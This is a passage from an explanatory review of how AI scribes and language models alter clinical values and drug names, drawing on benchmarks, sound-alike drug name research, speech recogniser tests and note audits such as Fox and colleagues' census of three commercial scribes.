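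Models can also calculate values that nobody requested. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that the model in a Taiwanese handover system sometimes produced an average body temperature that no one had documented. Such a figure can mislead even when it is correct, because an average of 37.5°C can conceal a fever of 39°C. The model may also miscalculate it. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that even frontier models needed long chains of written reasoning for basic calculations, and that splitting numbers into several tokens made this worse.

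How often a language model invents a value seems to depend heavily on the model. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which GPT-4 invented 3 scores and LLaMA-2 invented 27 when extracting cognitive test scores from several hundred clinical notes. The comparison is biased towards GPT-4, because the researchers built their answer key by correcting GPT-4's output, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, a rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

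### Finding a value is easier than comparing or counting

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested these skills separately. Their benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, uses the vital signs of 200 patients from a US hospital database, each with between 1 and 50 sets of readings. It has four kinds of question:

- Retrieval: what was the patient's heart rate at a given time?
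- Arithmetic: what was the mean arterial pressure, given the two blood pressure readings?
- Comparison: when did a reading first fall below a threshold, or when was it highest?
- Aggregation: how many sets of readings met a certain condition?

The researchers presented the same values in three formats: a structured list of labelled fields, a fixed sentence pattern, and varied sentences modelled on real clinical notes. They put the questions to 17 models and accepted only exact answers. They report that the benchmark has 1,624 questions, but their counts for the separate tasks add up to 1,424.

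The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, first with the structured list and then with the note-style text.

| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 99 | 97 / 94 | 87 / 72 | 79 / 62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 / 96 | 97 / 93 | 95 / 83 | 83 / 72 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 100 / 96 | 96 / 92 | 94 / 79 | 74 / 62 |
| Qwen3, 8B, reasoning mode | 100 / 88 | 97 / 94 | 94 / 77 | 77 / 63 |
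| Gemma 3, 4B | 100 / 92 | 79 / 73 | 63 / 40 | 42 / 31 |
| MedGemma, 4B | 98 / 91 | 71 / 69 | 2 / 2 | 16 / 15 |

Of the four tasks, retrieval is the closest to copying a result into a note, and most models did it well. GPT-5, the most accurate on note-style text, got about 3 of 240 questions wrong. Comparison and aggregation were much harder, especially with note-style text. These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

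Summarizing a record takes comparison and counting as well as copying, for example to find the latest potassium, the highest blood pressure or the number of fevers in a week. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) gives two examples of errors from home monitoring. One summary understated a patient's peak systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, as 150 mmHg and put the episode in the wrong half-hour. Another described blood pressure as within normal limits on a day when the systolic reading was 177 mmHg, well above the study's threshold of 140 mmHg.

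Training on medical text did not reliably improve scores. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored lower than Gemma 3 on all four tasks. On the comparison task it scored 2%, against 63% for Gemma 3, a gap so large that some of it may come from answers in the wrong format, which the exact scoring would have rejected. Another medical model, MediPhi, got 22% of the arithmetic questions right with the structured list, against 76% for the general model it came from. Two medical models trained on worked reasoning did improve on their base model on the comparison and aggregation tasks with the structured list.

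To find which features of clinical notes cause errors, Nguyen and colleagues then altered the fixed sentence pattern one feature at a time and repeated the counting questions. Missing units and abbreviations such as "HR" and "RR" were the main causes, and together they caused more errors than either did alone. Changing the punctuation or the order of the readings made little difference. The researchers suggest that full names and units help a model to connect each number with the right measurement. For instance, 97 without a label or unit could be a heart rate, an oxygen saturation or a temperature in Fahrenheit. Clinicians routinely abbreviate and omit units because other clinicians can usually tell which measurement is meant.

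Some of the gap between structured and note-style text may come from errors in the note-style texts themselves. The researchers checked 100 of these texts by hand and found 96 correct. A 4% error rate could account for much of the small drop in retrieval. It is less likely to explain the larger drops in comparison and aggregation, although errors could add up over a long series of readings.

### The source is already wrong

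An AI scribe can also reproduce an error spoken during the consultation. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver. Medical students acted the parts, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the errors (55%), and the other's contained 12 (60%).

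Most of the interpreting errors that reached the notes were in the interpreter's English versions of what the patient had said. One scribe passed on 8 of these 10 errors and the other passed on all 10. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician, the first scribe passed on 3 and the second passed on 2. In one case, a patient said in Spanish that a problem had begun three months ago, the interpreter said more than three months, and both notes gave the longer period. Neither note mentioned the conflict, although the recording contained both versions.

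The scribes may have relied more on English speech than on Spanish, or more on the clinician's voice than on anyone else's. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the final notes, so they could not tell, and some of the omissions they counted may have been unrelated to the interpreter. In one case, a clinician told a patient in English not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, and both the interpreter and one scribe left out the limit. The scribe could have dropped it on its own while shortening the conversation. The percentages are only a rough guide because the study tested two products on 20 scripted errors in August 2025.

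In another scenario, both notes recorded the clinician's advice correctly, but the patient was still at risk. The clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol (paracetamol) tablets every six hours. The interpreter told the patient every four hours, and both scribes recorded six. Each tablet contains 500 mg, so the recorded dose was 4,000 mg a day, while the interpreter's instruction allowed 6,000 mg. A doctor checking either note against their own words would not find the interpreter's error.

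## Why are similar drug names confused, and do AI scribes confuse them?

Look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) drug names, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine, resemble each other in writing or speech. People confuse them when they misread handwriting, mishear a spoken order, click the wrong line of a menu or take the wrong box from a shelf. The World Health Organization's 2023 report *Medication safety for look-alike, sound-alike medicines* also covers drugs with similar packaging, colours or shapes. An AI scribe works only from sound and text, so only similar names can cause it to confuse drugs.

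### What makes two names confusable

Most medicines have a generic name, which identifies the active substance, and one or more brand names chosen by manufacturers. The WHO assigns international generic names, many of them built from shared stems such as "-vir" for antiviral drugs and "-mab" for monoclonal antibodies. The stem helps a clinician guess what an unfamiliar drug does, but it also makes the names of related drugs look and sound alike. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, analysed 7,987 of these international names and concluded that they could cause errors.

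A brand name can be confused with a generic name as well as with another brand name. A 2021 review by Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors*, lists the pairs Prozac and Provera (two brands), penicillin and penicillamine (two generics), and Soriatane and sertraline (a brand and a generic).

The dose may not reveal the mistake. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine both come as 25 mg and 50 mg tablets, so either dose is plausible for either drug. In one case from the review, a US nurse gave an elderly man 10 mg of hydromorphone instead of 10 mg of morphine. Ten milligrams was an ordinary dose of morphine but a large overdose of hydromorphone, a stronger opioid, and he died on his way home. In another case, an infant took the cancer drug mercaptopurine for a month instead of mercaptamine. The infant's blood cell counts fell but recovered after staff noticed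 the error.

Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, tested whether some names are inherently easier to confuse. They showed or played 77 drug names to 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians in conditions that made the names hard to see, hear or remember. The names that caused more errors in these tests also tended to cause more errors at a national US pharmacy chain. The correlation was 0.50, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between names. Lambert and colleagues also note that a name can be confused with several others. For example, people confuse hydroxyzine with hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide and Thorazine.

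### How often people get the drug wrong

Wrong-drug errors affect about one in a thousand prescriptions dispensed by US pharmacies and one in a thousand hospital orders, according to *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?* (Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter, 2015). Most do little harm, but a few are fatal.

Bryan and colleagues' review gives a much lower range, from 0.00003% to 0.0022% of prescriptions, but both percentages are miscalculated. The higher one comes from 244 errors in 113,346 prescriptions at a Delhi hospital, which is 0.22%. The lower one comes from 395 potential mix-ups in 1,420,091 US prescriptions, which is 0.028%. The corrected range, 0.28 to 2.2 per thousand, includes the estimate of one per thousand. The review's projection of 2.2 million such errors a year in the UK is also consistent only with the corrected Delhi figure.

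The original studies that Bryan and colleagues review found that confused names cause between 6% and 15% of medication errors, depending on the setting and the definition. Writers often claim the share is a quarter, which Bryan and colleagues traced to sources that were not original studies, or that had found a lower share.

Voluntary reports are better evidence of which drug names people confuse than of how often they confuse them. *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors* cites 26,604 reports to the United States Pharmacopeia, a standards body, between 2003 and 2006, 1.4% of which involved harm to a patient. Staff are more likely to notice and report an error that causes harm, so the true share of errors that cause harm is probably lower.

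### Measuring how alike two names are

Edit distance is the smallest number of single letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine both begin with "hydr" and end with "zine", so only the middle letters differ:

- hydr-**oxy**-zine
- hydr-**ala**-zine

Replacing o with a, x with l and y with a gives an edit distance of 3, in names of 11 letters.

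Another method compares overlapping pairs of letters. Hydroxyzine contains ten pairs (hy, yd, dr, ro, ox, xy, yz, zi, in, ne), and so does hydralazine (hy, yd, dr, ra, al, la, az, zi, in, ne). They share six pairs. The score is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names, or 2 × 6 ÷ 20 = 60%.

Phonetic measures account for sound. Editex, for example, adds one point for replacing a letter with another from the same sound group, such as one vowel for another, and two points for any other replacement. It treats y as a vowel, so turning "oxy" into "ala" scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 points, whereas replacing all three letters with letters from other sound groups would score 6.

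The two spelling measures give these results for other pairs:

| Pair | Edit distance | Letters in the longer name | Shared letter pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin, penicillamine | 3 | 13 | 76% |
| hydroxyzine, hydralazine | 3 | 11 | 60% |
| metoprolol, metoclopramide | 8 | 14 | 55% |
| Rapamune, verapamil | 5 | 9 | 53% |
| Cetraben, cetirizine | 5 | 10 | 25% |
| ibuprofen, nifedipine | 9 | 10 | 12% |

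Similarity scores do not capture every reason people confuse drug names. Metoprolol, a heart drug, and metoclopramide, which treats nausea, are eight edits apart, but prescribers mix them up, probably in part because both begin with "meto" and so appear close together in an alphabetical menu.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses similarity scores to screen new brand names. The FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* describes the software, which compares a proposed name with those in several drug databases and combines a spelling score with a sound score. The FDA treats a pair as highly similar at 70% or above, moderately similar from 55% to 69%, and of low similarity at 54% or below. For a highly similar pair, it assumes that a difference in strength or dose often won't prevent confusion. For a moderately similar pair, it checks whether the names start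 with the same letter, share a string of at least three letters, or belong to products with similar doses. This screening can keep confusing new brand names off the market, but it doesn't address names already in use.

### Capital letters and reasons for treatment

"Tall Man" lettering capitalises the letters that differ between similar drug names, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAzine. US regulators and safety bodies endorsed it, and many hospitals adopted it. Zhong and colleagues (2016) examined 12 mix-ups, chosen in advance, over nine years at 42 US children's hospitals. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, these errors were rare before the lettering was introduced and no less frequent afterwards. A modest benefit would be hard to detect when errors are rare, and Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter argued that the question still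 needed a definitive study.

Laboratory results are somewhat better. Bryan and colleagues judged the lettering marginally effective, and found that it helped people more when they knew what it was for. Because it only helps readers, it would not help a speech recogniser tell two spoken names apart, although capitals in the draft might prompt a clinician to look twice at a drug name.

Asking prescribers why they are ordering a drug gives them another chance to notice a mistake. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, studied a Chicago hospital and its clinics, where the ordering system displayed an alert if a patient's problem list contained no condition that the ordered drug treats. For example, an order for metformin would trigger the alert if the list did not include diabetes.

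The researchers looked for cases in which the prescriber abandoned the order and, within five minutes, ordered a similarly named drug for the same patient. Two clinicians checked the records and excluded any case where the first drug had a plausible use. The researchers identified 176 intercepted errors among 127,458 alerts, or 1.4 per thousand. In 100 of these, the prescriber started to order fluticasone, a steroid, and then chose its nasal form, which has the same active ingredient. Without those cases, the rate falls to 0.6 per thousand. The study had no comparison group, so some prescribers might have caught the mistake without an alert.

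The 176 errors involved 39 pairs of names, 36 of which were missing from the most widely circulated list of confusing names. About half the pairs began with the same three letters, and these accounted for 81% of the errors. As Galanter and colleagues suggest, this pattern fits people choosing names from menus. Mishearing follows a different pattern. "Rapamune" and "verapamil" share "rapam" but differ in their first three and last three letters, so comparing the beginnings of names would not flag them.

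A newer tool in London makes the prescriber choose the reason for treatment before it suggests a dose. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?* (2026) reports prescribing errors in 1.2% of orders placed with the tool, compared with 7.1% of standard orders. These figures cover all prescribing errors, including wrong doses, so they don't show how many drug mix-ups the tool prevented.

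The same article describes errors that electronic menus make easier. In 2024, a three-week-old baby died after a doctor selected sodium acid phosphate instead of sodium chloride from a drop-down list. In November 2025, a national alert warned NHS staff against recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, an unrelated drug. On some systems, typing "penicill" brings up only penicillamine. The patient's record then has no warning about penicillin, and a doctor may prescribe it.

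### When software hears the wrong drug

To find the likeliest words, a speech recogniser of the classic design multiplies two probabilities:

likelihood of the words given the sound ∝ (fit between the sound and the words) × (how common the words are in that context)

A rare drug name scores low on the second factor, how likely the word is, so the recogniser can choose a common name that fits the recording slightly less well. In an invented example, a doctor recommends Cetraben, a skin cream, and the sound fits "Cetraben" three times as well as "cetirizine", an antihistamine. If cetirizine is ten times as common in the recogniser's training text, the recogniser favours it by 10 to 3. If the doctor adds "apply the cream twice a day", and this makes cetirizine 20 times less likely, the recogniser favours Cetraben by 3 to 0.5. Many newer recognisers are single neural networks that do not calculate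 the two factors separately, but they also learn which words are common.

Dictation software made similar errors before language models wrote notes. In one recording that Zhou and colleagues checked, a doctor dictated 4 mg of Rapamune, which suppresses the immune system, and the software wrote 4 mg of verapamil, which treats high blood pressure and heart conditions. A pharmacist would probably question the dose, because verapamil tablets usually start at 40 mg. In another draft, the software turned lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, into "layman will try". A reader would notice that error at once but could assume that the doctor meant verapamil.

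The same study shows that the software can also omit drug names. A doctor dictated allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye, but the draft listed only yellow dye. That list looked complete but left out three drugs the patient should avoid. The software can also get the names of conditions wrong. In one draft, it changed dengue, a viral infection, to DKA, the abbreviation for a dangerous complication of diabetes.

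Julia Scott, a hospital pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that she expects AI scribes to bring back the risks of spoken orders, such as penicillin being misheard as penicillamine. Her example was a prediction rather than a reported incident, but in a test in Ontario, 12 of 20 scribes recorded the wrong drug.

### How accurately speech recognisers capture medical terms

*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) measures how well speech recognisers handle medical vocabulary. It calculates word error rate only on terms from a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It counts a multi-word term as a single unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" is a complete miss, even though "insulin" is correct.

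Behling tested three freely available speech recognisers on two sets of recordings. One set had 543 short recordings of accented English that included real drug names. The other had the doctors' side of 57 mock British primary care consultations, which Fox and colleagues also used in their audit. The table shows the error rate for all words, then for medical terms.

| Recogniser | Accented English | Mock consultations |
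|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% / 30.6% | 20.2% / 25.2% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% / 30.8% | 19.1% / 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% / 18.6% | 42.8% / 24.5% |

The two general-purpose recognisers did worse on medical terms than on words overall, by about 8 points on the accented recordings and 4 to 5 points on the consultations. MedASR, which Google trained on about 5,000 hours of doctors' dictation, did much better on the medical terms in the accented recordings. But it got 42.8% of all words wrong in the consultations, evidently because training on dictation had not prepared it for conversation.

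Behling reported drugs, diagnoses and symptoms together, so these percentages are not error rates for drug names alone. The term list is Canadian and misses many Indian brands that speakers in the accented recordings used. When Behling let a language-processing model pick out the medical terms instead, error rates on those recordings were 8 to 10 percentage points higher. He ran the recognisers in their simplest configuration, and the ones in commercial scribes may do better.

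Dictation systems also make mistakes with other kinds of names. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested several systems on messages that mentioned people, products and apps. In English, every system wrote names correctly less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, for Deepgram, but it added only about 0.2 points to that system's overall error rate because names were 183 of 10,776 words. Much of the difference came from messages that people whispered or recorded near a fan, and no system had a clear gap in quiet recordings.

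Deepgram ran without its custom-vocabulary option, which lets a customer supply a list of expected words. A clinic could list its usual drugs or the patient's current medications. That should help with rare names, but it could also make the software write a listed drug when the doctor said something else, especially if the doctor has just switched the patient to a new drug.

### When the names sound nothing alike

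Some substitutions are unlikely to come from mishearing. The names ibuprofen and nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, have nine and ten letters and are nine single-letter edits apart. If a doctor said "ibuprofen" and the note had "nifedipine", the error more likely came from the language model that wrote the note. It might have picked up a drug from elsewhere in the conversation, or inserted one that seemed to fit the patient's condition.

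A model can also add a drug without replacing another. *AI_LectureNote* (2026) tested ways of cleaning up transcripts of medical lectures that mixed Korean and English. In one case the processing added "ibuprofen", which nobody had mentioned, and in another it confused antimetabolites with alkylating agents, two different classes of cancer drug. The study used lectures rather than consultations, but a scribe performs a similar step when it turns a rough transcript into readable prose.

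Garbled transcripts may encourage these errors. A model that receives "layman will try therapy" has to leave the phrase in, drop it or guess a drug. If it guesses, the note will contain a real drug name with no sign that the transcript was unclear. The correct guess would be "lamotrigine", but without the audio the clinician could not tell it from a wrong one.

Models also treat invented names as drugs if they contain familiar parts. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), researchers gave models made-up names with real drug endings, and the models often assigned them to the matching class, even "tablecillin", which joins an ordinary word to the ending of penicillin. Larger models generalised from endings more strongly in the multiple-choice test. The study did not involve writing notes, but it suggests that a language model could accept a misheard, nonexistent name as a plausible antibiotic.

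### Brand names and generic names

A doctor may say "Zoloft" and the scribe may write "sertraline", the generic name of the same antidepressant. The note is still faithful, but a comparison that required identical words would count this as an error.

Models use generic or brand names depending on the drug and the reader. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the drug names in chatbots' answers to mental health questions. Of the answers that mentioned sertraline or Zoloft, 76% used only the generic name. For lisdexamfetamine, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, only 24% did, and most included the brand name, Vyvanse, with or without the generic. Vyvanse appeared in 67% of these answers to clinicians and 85% of those to patients. The study suggests that a scribe may not keep the name the doctor used, but it did not test whether models match brands to generics correctly.

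Converting a brand name to a generic name adds a step that can go wrong, and the correct generic name can depend on the country. The FDA's guidance describes a patient who took digoxin instead of diltiazem because the two heart drugs had the same brand name, Dilacor, in different countries. A scribe could make the same mistake when a patient brings medicine from abroad.

Many brand names also have a suffix, such as XR for extended release, and the FDA reports that omitting it has led to errors within a product line. The name without the suffix often belongs to another product with the same ingredient but a different release speed or dosing schedule.

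### Why a wrong name passes a spelling check

A spelling check compares each word with a list of accepted words, not with what the doctor said. It would flag "lamotragine" but accept "verapamil" in place of "Rapamune", because verapamil is a real drug. Matching names against a drug vocabulary would also miss that substitution, although it would reject "layman will try".

*An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) tested an app in rural Bangladesh that read prescriptions by matching handwritten drug names against a dictionary of brands. The app wrongly accepted matches for 2 of 89 lines. In another run, it read Napa, a paracetamol syrup, as a morphine product and produced three false warnings about morphine interactions. When a match was less certain, the app asked the user to confirm its suggestion. The researcher testing it rejected 18 of 28 suggestions,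 but accepted Relaxo, a muscle relaxant, for a line that read Rolac, a painkiller.

Checking drug names against the source text catches a different set of errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a check that accepts a drug only if its name appears in the text that scanning software extracted from the prescription. This can stop a model from inventing a drug, but not from repeating a name that the scanner misread as another plausible word. An early version required an exact match and rejected correct names that the scanner had spelled slightly differently. A looser match accepts those names but also makes it easier for a similar but wrong name to pass.

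For a scribe, the equivalent check compares the note with the transcript. It would catch nifedipine in the note if the transcript had ibuprofen, but it would miss cetirizine if the speech recogniser had written that in place of Cetraben. Comparing the drug with the reason for treatment might not reveal the second error, since a doctor could recommend either product for an itchy rash.

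## How often do AI-written notes and summaries contain an altered value or drug name?

Few researchers have counted altered numbers or drug names separately, so any rate for them has to come from studies of errors in general. Most audits report how many notes contain an error of any kind and sort the errors into broad types, such as omissions and hallucinations. The reported error rates run from about 1% to almost 100%, because some researchers calculate them per sentence and others per note, and because reviewers apply different standards.

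### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues provide the most detailed count. They audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations. They collected most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. Fifty-seven of the consultations were mock British primary care visits between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves.

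The paper identifies the products only as A, B and C. Scribes B and C worked from audio recordings. Scribe A received each transcript as text, so its notes could not contain speech recognition errors. It wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats.

Language models did most of the searching. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of the 5,898 by comparing the note with the transcript, and another model settled their disagreements. About one in ten survived, leaving 618 findings.

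These findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but Scribe A's easier input may explain part of that gap. The share also varied by type of consultation. It was 43.4% for the British mock visits, 28.3% for the US visits and 13.5% for ten scenarios that one researcher wrote without trying to provoke errors. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of consultations.

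The 618 findings include duplicates, because several searches could find the same wrong dose. A model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, which gave about 265 errors, or roughly one for every two notes. A cruder method, based on how similar the descriptions were, gave 352 to 529 errors.

The scribes also had no patient records. In 93 findings, a scribe invented the patient's name or sex, and one patient's inaudible name was recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another 44 findings were invented dates. Excluding these two groups, 24.8% of notes still had a finding.

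Two clinicians checked separate samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. One, an author of the study, confirmed 20 of 21, and the other, who was not involved in the study, confirmed all 12. False alarms are probably uncommon among the 618 findings, although clinicians may tend to agree with any flag they are asked to confirm. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software but used none of their products in the audit.

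### Findings about doses, results and drug names

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medication lists. These come to about 47 distinct errors, or 8 per 100 notes. Some are omissions, such as a note that records a new prescription but not the allergy status the patient has just given. Others are substitutions, including cetirizine for Cetraben and nifedipine for ibuprofen. Fox and colleagues did not report how many errors were of each type.

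A smaller group of 21 findings concerns diabetes test values, but all of them come from four consultations. Many of them could be a single result that several searches flagged in several notes. The 13 findings on vital signs also come from four consultations, and 12 of them are from Scribe C. These findings are good evidence that such errors happen, but they come from too few consultations to show reliably how often.

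The clearest count of wrong numbers comes from the search for wrong doses and measured values, which produced 115 important candidates. Of these, 37 (32%) survived review, the highest share for any kind of error, compared with 6% for omissions. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a reviewer can settle the question. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a symptom is a matter of judgement.

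If each of the 37 findings came from a different note, 6.5% of notes had a wrong dose or measured value. The other searches may have found more wrong numbers, and the first model may have missed some.

Fox and colleagues did not search for wrong drug names. Grading them properly would have required matching each name to a standard medical vocabulary, which their design did not include. They found the wrong drugs they report while searching for other errors, so the census gives no rate for altered drug names.

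### The same candidates under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewing model's instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with their 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with a new instruction but the same transcripts and settings.

The original instruction was to refute a candidate if the model could defensibly do so or was uncertain. It also excluded standard abbreviations, reasonable clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial. The new instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

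| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with another model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, the model accepted every candidate that had survived the original review, plus 889 others. Depending on the review, the share of these same notes found to contain an error was therefore about a quarter or nearly all. The result also varied by model, with GPT-5.5 flagging twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

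No answer key exists to show which rate is right. The strict rate probably undercounts the errors doctors would want to fix, because the two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors.

Fox and colleagues report that two software companies found that the error rates measured in their own products depended on how the notes were reviewed. Vachhani and colleagues reduced the share of notes flagged from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation. Bergman and colleagues found errors in 24.4% of notes when the reviewer was automated and in 6.2% when clinicians reviewed unaided. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish the rule their reviewers followed.

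Counts of wrong numbers should depend less on the rule for accepting errors than counts of plans recorded as completed actions. The strict reviewers accepted 37 of the 115 candidate doses and values, so accepting all of them would only triple the count. They accepted 25 of the 552 candidates for misrecorded plans, so that count could rise 22-fold. These limits cover only the candidates that reached the final review. The first model had set aside another 7,780 candidates of all kinds as unimportant, and nobody checked those.

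### Audits by people

Biro reports a simulation in which reviewers found 127 errors in 44 drafts produced by two AI scribes. At least one error appeared in 31 drafts (70%). Of the errors, 88 were omissions and 10 were "wrong output", the category that would include most altered values. If all 10 were altered values in different drafts, 23% of drafts would have had one. The real share is probably lower, because the category covers any incorrect statement.

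Wrong output made up 8% of Biro's errors and 33.5% of Fox and colleagues' findings, but the rates per note were much closer, at 0.23 errors for Biro and 0.37 findings, some of them duplicates, for Fox and colleagues. Biro's reviewers counted many more omissions, which made every other type a smaller share of the total. An error type's share of all errors is therefore not a reliable measure of how often scribes make that error.

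Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied notes from real visits in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis used one AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts themselves. They reported that 18% of the drafts had an omission, 11.5% had a hallucination, and 9.3% misstated something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. About a third of the drafts had at least one of these problems or biased wording. The omission rate was close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found.

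Several of the published examples of errors involve medication. One draft gave an improper dose in the plan, another wrongly said that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, and another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. But the rating form had no category for doses or numbers, so these errors are mixed in with the others, and Taylor and colleagues do not report how many there were.

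The physicians also rated the drafts largely from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, rather than against a transcript. A physician might well notice a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned, but could easily forget whether a patient reported taking 20 mg or 40 mg. This method probably misses more wrong numbers than checking the drafts against a recording would.

The main evidence in favour of AI scribes comes from Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. In a Toronto laboratory, they played recordings of four simulated primary care visits to six scribes and compared the output with verbatim transcripts and physicians' notes. They looked specifically for errors in numbers and medication names and found none, although every product left something out.

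Six scribes and four visits give only 24 combinations. If scribes altered a number or drug name in 12% of notes, a test of 24 independent notes would still find no alterations about one time in twenty. This test was weaker than one with 24 independent notes because all six scribes processed the same four recordings. The recordings were also publicly available, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may have trained on them.

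The result does not cover every medical term either. One scribe shortened "Colles fracture", a type of wrist fracture, to "fracture", and in another case the term became "dog fracture". Ha and colleagues classified these errors as generalisations, but using the wrong name for a condition is also a failure of terminological fidelity. The Ontario test, in which 12 of 20 scribes recorded the wrong drug, also suggests that an error-free result from a few recordings may not hold elsewhere.

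### Summaries of existing records

For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 100 emergency visits made in San Francisco between 2012 and 2023. Two OpenAI models from 2023 summarised the clinician's written note from each visit, and two trainee emergency doctors compared every summary with the original.

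| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |

Williams and colleagues counted a statement as inaccurate if it contradicted the original note, so an altered value would qualify. They sorted GPT-4's ten inaccuracies into categories, none of which was for changed doses or numbers. Three of the inaccuracies were wrong examination or scan results, including a test reported as positive when it was negative. Another summary listed acetaminophen as given when the doctor had only ordered it.

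The hallucination figure overstates the problem because 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations were text invented to fill gaps where the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes. A clinic working with complete records would not have those gaps. Other hallucinations would matter in practice, such as a dose of nitroglycerin spray that the patient never received.

Finding no altered numbers in 100 summaries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result may also reflect an easy task, because each model summarised a single note, typically about 800 words long, and did not have to find the latest potassium among twenty results or choose between an old dose and a new one.

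Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had small open models reword hospital notes. Gemini 2.5 then split a sample of the rewritten notes into single facts and checked each against the original. The original notes supported 90.3% of the facts in Llama 3.1's versions and 97.2% in Mistral's. Llama's versions averaged 68 facts and Mistral's averaged 105, so roughly seven facts per Llama note and three per Mistral note were unsupported.

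Cutting the notes into short chunks before rewriting kept more of the original facts but lowered the supported shares to 86.8% and 93.8%. The models sometimes lacked the context for a chunk and filled in plausible details. Measurement errors recurred, and in some cases a model mistook a blood pressure for a breathing rate. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of measurement errors.

Summaries can contain more wrong terms than wrong numbers. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and 31% gave the wrong name for the reopened vessel, so counting only wrong numbers would have missed most of them.

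### Rates per sentence, per note and per value

The lowest well-known rate comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found a hallucination in 1.47% of them. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The study had links to a vendor.

A rate per sentence always looks smaller than a rate per note, because a note has many sentences. If each sentence has the same independent chance *p* of containing an error, the share of notes with at least one error is

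1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

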